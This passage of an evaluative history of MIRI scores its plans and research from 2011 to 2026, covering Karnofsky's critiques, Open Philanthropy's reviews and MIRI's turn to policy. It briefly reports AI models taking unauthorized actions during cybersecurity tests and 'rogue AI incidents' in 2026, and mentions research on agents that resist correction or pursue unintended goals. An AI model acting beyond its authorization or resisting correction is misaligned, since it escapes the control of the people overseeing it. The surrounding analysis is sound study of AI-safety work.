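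Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. In July 2012 he publicly reviewed the institute's progress on each of the plan's 20 goals. The plan had no deadline, but he remembered hoping to do most of it by the end of 2012, about five months after his review. He also said the list had always been longer than the institute could manage.

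The first count in the table follows Muehlhauser's descriptions. In the stricter count, a delivered goal becomes partly delivered if the institute missed any of its subgoals. The last column revises the first count using later evidence, up to 2016.

| Goal | Record in July 2012 | First count | Stricter count | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | | | | |
| 1.1 Clarify the open problems | An overview essay; a series of posts promised | Partly | Partly | Delivered |
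| 1.2 Recruit researchers | Six associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers | Delivered | Partly | Delivered |
| 1.3 Solve open problems | Some progress in decision theory | Not | Not | Partly |
| 1.4 Estimate the level of AI risk | Scattered analysis; a simple model in progress | Not | Not | Not |
| **Outreach** | | | | |
| 2.1 Continue the Summit | Held in 2011, with corporate sponsors | Delivered | Delivered | Partly |
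| 2.2 Cultivate LessWrong | All five subgoals met | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| 2.3 Produce academic work for the public | More peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| 2.4 Build ties with allied communities | Dozens of hours of meetings and other contact | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| 2.5 Expand the volunteer program | Two to five times more work a month, by the institute's estimate | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
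| 2.6 Improve the websites | New site and introductions; no videos | Delivered | Partly | Delivered |
| 2.7 Apply for grants | Postponed | Not | Not | Delivered |
| 2.8 Reach the wider public | Little done; rationality books on hold | Not | Not | Partly |
| 2.9 Improve relations with donors | Database, updates and donor list | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| **Organization** | | | | |
| 3.1 Encourage a new rationality organization | Center for Applied Rationality running | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
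| 3.2 Improve transparency | Six of nine subgoals met | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 3.3 Train new staff and fellows | Materials in preparation | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 3.4 Secure lines of credit | Done | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| 3.5 Earn more on reserves | Large share moved to a savings account | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| 3.6 Raise staff standards | Work logs but no job descriptions | Partly | Partly | Partly |
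| 3.7 Advertise jobs | Done | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |

By the first count, the institute delivered 12 goals, partly delivered four and did not deliver four, for a completion rate of 70%. It delivered seven of the nine outreach goals and four of the seven organizational goals, but only one of the four research goals.

The stricter count doesn't give goals 1.2 and 2.6 full marks, which lowers the rate to 65%. The institute had planned five ways of finding researchers, including visits to universities and mathematics contests, but used only one, hiring them and recruiting associates. Muehlhauser thought the other four were not worth doing at the institute's level of funding. The institute also made no videos and wrote no articles for other websites, for much the same reason. Of the 35 subgoals alone, it met about 20, or 57%.

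Weighting the plan's 20 goals equally overstates how much the institute achieved, because opening a savings account counts as much as solving the problems of Friendly AI. Solving research problems was the first of the institute's three strategies, so a reader might reasonably give the four research goals half the total weight, or 12.5% each. The other 16 goals would then count for about 3% each.

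| Count | All goals equal | Research carries half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| First count, July 2012 | 70% | 58% |
| Missed subgoals included | 65% | 50% |
| With hindsight, to 2016 | 80% | 73% |

Judged by later events, four marks go up and one goes down. The book on rationality, whose delay particularly disappointed one LessWrong reader, came out in 2015, but it collected the original posts rather than turning them into the "readable, marketable books" the institute had planned in 2011. The goal of reaching the public therefore rises only to partly delivered. The institute gets partial credit for work on open problems because it began holding week-long mathematical workshops in November 2012. It later sought grants, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, reviewed its research for one in 2016.

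A later financial audit would not change the score, because the transparency goal also called for five independent board members, and the institute dropped that plan after deciding that a smaller board was more efficient. In July 2012 it was still looking for a bookkeeper to prepare for an audit.

The list of open problems soon became outdated. Muehlhauser based his partial credit on his own essay *So You Want to Save the World*, which now carries a notice calling it "very out-of-date" and referring readers to MIRI's later research agenda. The institute eventually clarified its open problems, but they had changed somewhat since the 2012 list.

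The institute did the opposite of what it had planned for the Summit. In *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, a LessWrong discussion of the plan, a reader asked why the institute would spin off its rationality training to concentrate on Friendly AI but keep its conference. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, which did not continue it in its original form. The sale was probably sensible for an organization that wanted to do research.

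Some of the July 2012 marks have little support beyond Muehlhauser's word. He described the institute's work on relationships with other communities as mostly invisible, and the number of volunteers was an estimate. But anyone could check the Summit or the new website, and he was willing to record failures. The institute's promises for a year without extra money are a firmer test than most of the numbered goals, and it seems to have kept all of them except the one about Yudkowsky's books.

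Muehlhauser concluded that the institute was "a bit behind" where he had hoped it would be. Fundraising had been difficult, and one donor had never paid a pledge of $46,000. Supporters wanted more research, which he said he had been trying to bring about since he took over. He attributed the delay mainly to the effort of founding another organization.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques for reasoning and making decisions, is the clearest case of the institute planning a new organization and then creating it. The institute ran two training programs in the summer of 2011, a short Minicamp and a longer Boot Camp. One of its 20 goals that August was to create a separate organization to continue them.

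Anna Salamon and Yudkowsky developed the curriculum while on the institute's staff, according to *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity*. The project was called "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org" until the institute announced the permanent name, CFAR, in May 2012. By that July CFAR had tax-exempt status, a website and a series of retreats that Muehlhauser called extremely well reviewed. He thought CFAR was perhaps the institute's most impressive achievement that year, because dozens of smaller pieces had to work together.

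CFAR would probably not have existed in that form without the institute, which supplied the teachers, the first courses and, through LessWrong, much of the audience. CFAR's effect on AI risk is much harder to judge. The institute wanted people to reason better partly because they might become staff or donors, but it also wanted to stop teaching them itself so it could concentrate on research. In the short run, setting up CFAR took time away from that research.

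CFAR's later plans were easier to score in one respect, because they included a deadline. In *Metrics and Milestones*, a grant proposal, CFAR promised regular newsletters, quarterly financial reports to its board and annual public reviews within six months of receiving the money. The institute had set itself several similar tasks in 2011 without dates.

But an organization can meet even specific goals without achieving much. CFAR once set out to create a measure of its strategic usefulness and start tracking it. It did both, then decided that raising the score was no longer the right aim. A critic pointed out that an organization might reasonably do this after finding a flaw in its measure, but that outsiders couldn't tell this apart from an organization reacting to disappointing scores.

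### GiveWell's conversations with the institute

While the Singularity Institute was drafting its plan, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was asking how anyone could tell whether its work was any good. People kept asking him about the institute. In a post from GiveWell (2010), he agreed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

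In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows program, and others at the institute. He asked for something "impressive", meaning an achievement that many people had attempted and few had managed, such as a patent, a commercially useful invention or a respected publication. He explained that the mission did not strictly need any of these, but that people with rare insight ought to be able to produce some, and that trying to do so would hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions.

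The institute's representatives replied that they were trying to publish in academic journals. They said they had few such achievements partly because the institute had often changed direction, and gave Flare as an example. They were also wary of inventions, because knowledge that helped people build general AI might lead to an unfriendly one sooner. Karnofsky suggested harmless products such as speech recognition or translation software, but the two sides did not agree.

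Another idea from that conversation was the "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognized experts that Michael Vassar, the president, wanted to assemble to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition. The panel would have demonstrated the institute's general competence, but it is not among the 20 goals in the plan published six months later.

Someone later complained that nobody in the institute's leadership had seen Karnofsky's notes before he published them. Karnofsky answered that Vassar had arranged the meeting, and the notes credit some of the corrections to Amy Willey, the chief operating officer. Still, the complaint suggests that it was hard for an outside evaluator to know who could speak for the plans of an organization this small and informal.

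Karnofsky then corresponded with the donor Jaan Tallinn in May and June 2011 about whether the institute's basic argument was right. Much of the material for a longer critique came from those exchanges.

### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He argued that, for the time being, withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. He made three objections to its argument and then criticized the institute as an organization.

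Karnofsky's first objection was that a Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous even if its designers had a formal proof that its goals were safe and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, because the designers would be relying entirely on a complicated theory that nobody had tested. The proof might contain an error, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might misunderstand the world.

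Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had assumed advanced AI would be an agent rather than a tool. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would calculate the best action and then take it. Karnofsky argued that programmers could separate calculating from acting in almost any software, so they could build a very intelligent tool that only showed its conclusions. He thought people could test such a tool safely and even use it to work out how to make a safe agent.

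Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. Specialized AI might transform the world before general AI arrived, or programmers might find that making a system intelligent already involved making it helpful. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

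His criticisms of the organization were more concrete. He found few prominent people who endorsed the institute's specific views, and thought its staff overrated their own rationality. They seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and popular books, though the institute's mission was to develop Friendly AI or a theory of it. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, and had not explained the theft to his satisfaction.

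Karnofsky welcomed the 2011 plan as a step toward transparency but did not see the institute commit to any clear measures of its performance. He thought its goals were either very basic, such as designing a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers. The scoring table largely supports him. Some goals were clear enough for Muehlhauser to mark as failures, but the only numerical target among them was the five-member board, which the institute abandoned.

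### The replies

Muehlhauser had read a draft and largely agreed with the criticisms of the institute's past competence. He thought Karnofsky's arguments were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, but that where they were wrong, the institute had failed to explain itself clearly in writing.

Yudkowsky replied that a tool powerful enough to matter would have hidden dangers of its own, and that its designers would need the same rare expertise in predicting how a piece of mathematics would affect the things people value. Muehlhauser added that agents would be more useful than tools, so even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument, writing that a team reckless enough to release an agent for the sake of power would be unlikely to slow down and apply a theory of Friendliness.

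Muehlhauser thought the first objection depended on the second. If tools were not a safer alternative, Karnofsky had shown only that research on Friendliness could reduce the risk without removing it, which the institute already accepted. Muehlhauser replied to the third objection that a research team would not commit to one design decades in advance, and that part of its job would be to work out which research was likely to stay relevant.

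He defended the time spent on outreach as a necessary first stage. A serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem, and the institute had neither. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the institute's activities did not match its mission. But it also means that the research goals, on which the institute scored worst, were largely out of reach when it published them.

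In an exchange about management, Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organization, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Donors had kept it going long enough to find Muehlhauser, and Yudkowsky thought the recent improvements had needed that money. Muehlhauser pointed out that many of the improvements had cost very little and were standard advice in a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. When he first telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

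Karnofsky read the replies and was not persuaded. He wrote that Muehlhauser had explained how valuable it would be to deal with AI risk, but not how likely it was that a donor could help. He also thought that the broader an organization's mission, the more impressive its people should be.

The critique gave donors an outside judgment of the institute, and the institute's director publicly accepted a good part of it. The critique probably did not cause most of the institute's reforms, because the strategic plan, the change of leadership and the donor database all came before it.

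### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Four years later, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had changed his views on AI risk, the effective altruism community and how to recognize a promising idea. He explained his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

In 2012 he assumed that any important subject had recognized experts. He thought that computer scientists who did not endorse the institute's arguments probably knew of strong objections they had not bothered to write down. He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in AI. They were mostly uninterested in the question, or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no particular refutation in mind. By early 2015 he had concluded that the subject had no established experts.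 He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI.

He also became less confident about tools. If his argument explained AI researchers' lack of interest, he would have expected them to make it, but he had not seen them do so. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Modern AI systems were also harder to inspect than he had assumed. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

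His opinion of the institute changed less. He wrote that MIRI had improved its operations and addressed some of his criticisms, especially those about its lack of focus, but did not say those criticisms had been wrong in 2012. He still thought much of the effective altruism community gave too little weight to feedback, meaning the chance to try something, see how it goes and adjust.

The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 influenced Karnofsky most. He had skimmed the book before its release and found its message very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years without much success, though stated more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or dismiss it. Instead, it received a great deal of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that the problem was real.

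## MIRI's research plans from 2013 to 2026

In April 2013, after other organizations had taken over the Summit and the rationality training, MIRI announced that it would do only research. It considered the short-term goals of its 2011 plan "largely accomplished". Over the next 13 years it changed course three more times. It first published a mathematical research agenda, then moved most of its effort into private research, and finally set out to persuade governments and the public to stop the race to build superintelligent AI.

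### The turn to mathematics

MIRI doubted that further outreach would do much good, and other groups were taking over that work. MIRI (2013) pointed out that the Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge centre had the prestige of famous universities, which MIRI could not match. MIRI chose mathematics partly because mathematicians could contribute without sharing its views. Research on AI strategy rests on assumptions that many academics may reject, but anyone with the right training can understand a clearly stated mathematical problem. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

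MIRI planned to hold several more workshops in 2013, probably with four to eight people each and at a cost of about $5,000. Yudkowsky would write up several open problems, and MIRI would host several visiting fellows. The plan left open whether MIRI would hire mathematicians, so either outcome would have been consistent with it.

Luke Muehlhauser, still the executive director, reviewed the year in a series of posts, MIRI's *2013 in Review*. The post on mathematics records five workshops with 35 different researchers. MIRI held the workshops it had planned, though three of the four held after the plan were larger than it had expected. It also published descriptions of four open problems in Friendly AI, but Yudkowsky was the lead author of only one.

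Muehlhauser judged this work against three goals: finding people to hire, introducing researchers to the subject and making progress on the problems. The April plan includes only the last of these as an aim, so he may have settled on the other two later. He thought MIRI had met all three, though the workshops had led to less independent research than he had hoped. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who had both attended workshops in 2013, joined the staff in April 2014.

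Muehlhauser felt that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous 13 years combined. He added that Yudkowsky alone had done far more in those earlier years if unpublished work counted, a claim nobody outside MIRI could test.

### Output and value

Muehlhauser's counts show how MIRI's work shifted over two years.

| Output | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical papers and reports | 10 | 14 |
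| Papers and chapters on AI strategy | 12 | 5 |
| Analysis posts | 23 | 15 |
| Interviews with experts | 16 | 54 |
| Research workshops | 5 | 1 |

Seven of the ten technical reports from 2013 were unusually short. Two of the five strategy papers counted for 2014 had already been counted for 2013, and Carl Shulman had mentioned a third, on the ethics of AI, in 2011.

A bigger problem is that none of the counts shows whether the work was useful. MIRI had no quantitative way to tell how well its research on strategy was meeting its goals. Muehlhauser could offer only his own impressions, some web traffic figures and a few conversations with readers, and suggested surveying the people MIRI hoped to influence. In the operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, he admitted that MIRI had found no good measure of what it cared about. He had spent too much time on payroll, databases and other routine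 systems, and had set no deadline for developing a measure because the task felt too abstract.

The interviews show how a count can differ from value. Each one took a few hours of staff time, while an analysis post took between five and 60 hours. MIRI published 16 interviews in the second half of 2013, or 2.7 a month, and Muehlhauser set a target of at least four a month for 2014. MIRI's *2014 in review* (2015) reports 54 for the year, or 4.5 a month. By this report's scoring rule, MIRI delivered the goal, exceeding it by about 12%.

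But in mid-2014 MIRI made the interviews a lower priority because each new one seemed to add less than the one before. It still met the target because staff had begun nearly all of the 54 interviews in 2013 or early 2014. If they had started fewer by then, the same sensible decision would have made MIRI miss the target.

*Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) moved MIRI further toward mathematics. Muehlhauser said he was more confident than before in leaving outreach and most strategy research to other groups. The plan's top three goals were to produce more technical research, recruit researchers and raise money. Technical output rose, and MIRI grew from one full-time technical researcher to four by March 2015, but Muehlhauser wrote that growth had fallen short of his goals because he had too few staff to run new recruiting projects. Fundraising fell far short of a target that he called very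 ambitious and had soon stopped pursuing.

Leaving outreach to others worked well. Muehlhauser wrote that public attention to MIRI's concerns had increased massively in 2014, mostly through other people's efforts, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

### The agent foundations agenda

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. MIRI released an agenda for this research in late 2014 and early 2015, and later named its approach agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoning agent should handle logic, decisions and self-reference. An extract in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* sets out three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues its assigned goals, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent cooperates while its designers correct their inevitable mistakes.

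Soares, who became executive director in 2015, explained the reasoning in a 2016 appeal from MIRI. He thought that only a small share of possible designs for a very intelligent AI could be aligned, and that developers were unlikely to find one of them unless they understood in some detail how their systems reasoned. MIRI therefore hoped its mathematical ideas would lead the field to build kinds of AI that were easier to understand than the machine learning of the day, with repairing existing systems a secondary aim.

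Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, compared the agenda's first year with what MIRI had expected.

| Problem | What it asks | Expected progress | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | How to judge unproved mathematical claims, and how an agent can learn about a world that contains it | Modest | Sizable |
| Decision theory | How an agent should choose, for example when other agents can read its code | Modest | Modest |
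| Vingean reflection | How an agent can trust a successor that may be smarter than it is | Modest | Modest |
| Error tolerance | How to build an agent that accepts correction | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | How to describe good goals to an agent | Limited | Limited |

Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, acknowledged the weak result on error tolerance, the problem closest to keeping a real machine under control. Bourgon suggested that the problem might be harder than MIRI had thought, or might have to wait for progress on logical uncertainty. The ratings are hard to use as a score because MIRI had published no mid-year plan in 2015, Bourgon gave the expectations and results together, and readers can't tell what separates "modest" from "sizable".

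Soares set one much clearer benchmark in 2015, a "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. It is separate from its environment, as a player is from a video game, whereas a real AI is part of the world it reasons about. A naturalized version would describe an agent that is part of its environment. Soares called the goal very ambitious, and MIRI did not meet it.

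### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory deals with uncertainty about facts, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. It assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. A person can know how to calculate π and still not know its quadrillionth digit. Logical uncertainty is the problem of giving sensible probabilities to claims that a calculation could settle, before anyone has finished the calculation.

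Bourgon describes two requirements. First, the probabilities should fit known logical relationships. For example, if a program outputs a single number, the probabilities that it outputs 3 and that it outputs 7 must not add up to more than 1. Second, the probabilities should fit observed patterns. Someone who has seen enough digits of π should come to expect 8 and 3 to appear equally often, even though nobody has proved that they do. In 2015 MIRI found one algorithm that met the first requirement and another that met the second, but the two methods seemed incompatible.

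*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, met both requirements with a single method that works like a betting market. Each mathematical claim has a ticket that pays $1 if the claim turns out to be true, and the ticket's price is the market's probability for the claim.

Suppose the tickets for "outputs 3" and "outputs 7" each cost 60 cents. A trader could sell one of each for $1.20 and would later owe at most $1, for a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. Or suppose the market price stays at 20 cents for tickets that pay $1 if some distant digit of π is an 8, though only one in ten such digits is an 8. A trader who sold those tickets would gain an average of 10 cents on each. A market that nobody can beat must avoid both mistakes.

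The paper gives a procedure for setting prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. It shows that good reasoning of this kind is possible and what it would look like, but the guarantee applies only in the long run, and the procedure is far too slow for practical use.

### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy did the most thorough outside evaluation of MIRI's research. Karnofsky, who had criticized MIRI in 2012, made the decision with his colleagues Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey.

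Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute, so it asked MIRI for a selection of work that favored newer staff. MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good. Four dealt with logical uncertainty. The fifth, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

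Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors. Olah and Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Two advisors read each of the four papers, and Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student). Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to compare impressions.

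They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research they might fund. The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisors thought the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have been considerably faster. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, though these results were only part of what it produced.

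MIRI had told Open Philanthropy in advance that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not MIRI had made real progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work with its researchers. If MIRI was right, the unfavorable reviews are weak evidence about the quality of its research. But then it is hard to see how an outsider could evaluate that research, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having.

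The reviews also give some reason to doubt MIRI's explanation. The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper found it impressive and believed that relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Outsiders could therefore recognize good work in at least one case. However, that paper belonged to an established field, the computer checking of proofs, so its reviewer needed less help from MIRI to understand it.

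The choice of papers caused a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MIRI had posted its 2016 appeal. One commenter found the review close to damning and noted that Open Philanthropy had put unusual effort into it. Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI that Open Philanthropy had left out the one paper written for academic readers. The commenter then bet Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favorable to MIRI's research.

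Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave it $500,000 instead. It made the grant partly because it was unsure of its own judgment. MIRI had worked on the alignment problem for years when few others did, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about the problem longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also wanted more people and a wider range of approaches in the field, and it credited MIRI with describing the problem early. Part of the money compensated MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. The grant is therefore weak evidence of how much Open Philanthropy valued the mathematics.

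### The larger grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy had expected to reconsider MIRI in depth after two years. In 2017, before the two years were up, it recommended $3.75 million over three years, and Shulman won the bet. The new grant came to $1.25 million a year, which was two and a half times the first grant and close to the annual sum Open Philanthropy had turned down.

Open Philanthropy's main reason for making a large grant to MIRI was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI.

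The 2016 review covered five results, including logical induction, which later changed Open Philanthropy's mind. The eight outside reviewers never saw logical induction because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano heard it presented.

Still, one enthusiastic expert is limited evidence, because a funder who asks enough people will probably find one. Open Philanthropy was also cautious about the review. After considering its advisors' opinions and arguments, it remained skeptical of MIRI's research overall. It had become more confident only that the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable, which can be a good reason for a funder to take a risk.

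### The advisors' judgment about deep learning

The advisors strongly agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Later events can partly test this view. Deep learning trains large networks of simple units by adjusting their connections, so nobody writes the system's reasoning by hand. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

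Ten of those 20 years have passed, and the first half of the condition looks increasingly likely to come true. In summer 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) noted that an OpenAI model had solved a well-known mathematical problem associated with Paul Erdős that people had been unable to solve. That September, Fortune (2026) reported another mathematical breakthrough by an OpenAI model. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models during cybersecurity tests. All these models were built with deep learning.

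The advisors also seem to have been right that agent foundations would be of little use for such systems. MIRI moved its main effort to other research in 2017, and its updates from 2020 and 2024 do not describe any company using the theory to make a working AI safer.

In MIRI's defense, it had never expected its theory to fit deep learning well. Soares had hoped that developers would move to more understandable designs, but they did not, and the plan probably could not have succeeded without that change. The advisors and MIRI therefore disagreed partly about whether a small nonprofit could influence how the whole field built AI, and on that question the advisors had the stronger case.

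The research the advisors preferred hasn't necessarily worked. They thought safety research would be most effective when closely tied to the latest machine learning. Much more of it now is, but the incidents that Fortune described still happened.

### The private research of 2017 to 2020

MIRI began a new set of projects in 2017 and asked donors to help it grow. MIRI (2017) reported that the year's fundraiser had passed its third and final target.

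The new work was closer to engineering than agent foundations had been, and much of it involved writing programs in Haskell. Soares later said the part that excited him most was an attempt to find new foundations for AI that people could align. These foundations would not depend on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that deep learning uses. MIRI kept most of the work private, mainly because it feared that its discoveries might help others build dangerous AI sooner. In 2011, its staff had given GiveWell a similar reason for being wary of inventions.

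At the end of 2017, MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten research staff in two years. MIRI (2019) reported that it had hired eight and that a ninth was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20. MIRI had also outgrown the plan Soares described in 2016, which was to eventually have 13 to 17 technical staff on a budget of $3 million to $4 million. It spent about $6 million in 2019.

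In December 2019 Soares told donors that research progress had been slower than expected but steady. He was disappointed to have spent so much time clearing up his own confusion, and expected exciting results "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

A year later, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some researchers left, others tried to rescue parts of the project, and MIRI began to reduce its alignment research. Soares did not know whether the researchers had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

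### Evaluating private research

In December 2019, a year before MIRI's leaders gave up on the project, the 2017 plan looked like a success to anyone relying on the public record. Outsiders could check that MIRI was meeting its goals for hiring and spending, but they could not check the research itself.

Soares's admission is believable because it was against MIRI's interest. But he did not include the evidence for it, and his three explanations would lead a funder to different decisions. Another team might deserve money to try again if the researchers carried out a good idea badly, but not if the theory was wrong. A donor could not tell from the announcement which explanation was right, though someone who could read the work might be able to.

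Private research is also less likely to influence anyone. After 2016, other researchers could read *Logical Induction* and build on it whether or not Open Philanthropy liked it. But unless they knew what MIRI had tried in its 2017 projects, they could not learn from the failures and might repeat them.

MIRI did publish some work in these years, but warned in 2020 that it was not representative of the whole, so it may be a poor guide to the private projects. The published work included *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors on how a machine learning system might come to pursue a goal different from the one its designers trained it for. That question applies directly to deep learning, and MIRI was pleased with how much discussion and new research the paper had prompted.

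Private research can still be evaluated. Dewey and Christiano assessed logical induction in confidence in 2016, and a funder could ask for the same arrangement with other private work, then publish the reviewer's overall judgment without the details. Donors would still have to trust the reviewer, and much can depend on the choice of reviewer, as it did in 2016.

Donors still supported MIRI generously. In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also funds work on existential risk, gave $903,000. Other donors gave about $1.1 million.

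### The return to public communication

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and found one after its outreach unexpectedly succeeded. In early 2023, Yudkowsky wrote an article for *Time* calling for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems. According to MIRI's *April 2024 newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing.

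MIRI changed its strategy that year and published the new one in 2024. It would now probably put policy and communication ahead of research, and its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. MIRI (2024) said it made the change because alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. Its leaders thought the new plan was also unlikely to succeed, but better than any other they knew of.

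This reversed the decision of 2013, when MIRI had left outreach to groups with more prestige. It also meant relying on MIRI's way of communicating, which Open Philanthropy had listed as a risk in 2016 because it thought this "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" style sometimes made AI researchers less willing to take the problem seriously.

The main results so far are a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the work of a technical governance team, which studies how governments could enforce a halt. The table compares what MIRI has done with its plans from December 2024 and December 2025.

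| Planned in | Plan | Record by late 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Publish a book | Published in September 2025; a *New York Times* bestseller | Delivered |
| 2024 | Publish governance papers | A research agenda, a draft treaty and other papers in 2025; six more papers in 2026 | Delivered |
| 2024 | Create an introductory resource on AI risk | A large online supplement to the book, which seems to be this resource | Delivered |
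| 2024 | Hire a few communications and governance staff in 2025 | About seven full-time communications staff by December 2025; number of new hires unclear | Unclear |
| 2025 | Follow AI news and respond to it | AI StopWatch, a news and commentary service that publishes every day | Delivered |
| 2025 | Produce less new material and help others use what exists | Support for a documentary made by others, but also a new daily publication | Partly |
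| 2025 | Turn general governance ideas into detailed proposals for politicians | A treaty summary and an article in *The Hill*; no clear record of finished proposals | Unclear |

The completion rate is 90% for the five plans with a clear record, and would be 64% if MIRI failed at the other two. This is much higher than the rate for the 2010 list of papers, partly because many of these plans depended mainly on MIRI's own staff and partly because several set no number or standard. For example, any two papers on governance would have fulfilled the plan to produce governance "papers", whatever their quality.

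Some of MIRI's work in 2026 went beyond its plans. The book had appeared in seven other languages by the end of June, and Soares took part in a public debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who endorsed a treaty to ban superintelligence at the end. MIRI had been unsure whether its old donors would pay for communication and policy. About 350 donors gave to MIRI at the end of 2025, and previous donors supplied 62% of the money. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, gave another $10 million in 2026.

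In December 2025, MIRI asked for money, arguing that the world needed to stop the race to superintelligence and that this would take international coordination. Members of Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum on the danger, but said that the Senate had had "no serious discussion about this existential threat". By the end of November, there was no international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development.

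The public debate changed during 2026, but MIRI was only one possible cause. That autumn MIRI said a global conversation about AI had begun, citing Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls from chief executives and more than a thousand employees of AI companies for a possible slowdown, and a series of rogue AI incidents. Those events could have started the conversation without the book. MIRI's years of warnings may have helped people see more quickly what the incidents meant, but to show this, an evaluator would need to ask some of the executives, employees and politicians what had changed their minds. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were said to be working on more powerful models while they investigated the incidents.

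MIRI has a little direct evidence about its audience. A survey taken before and after Soares's 2026 talk at Harvard suggested that the talk had affected listeners' views on existential risk from AI. Muehlhauser had proposed something similar in his 2013 review, which was to survey the people MIRI hoped to influence.

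## The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

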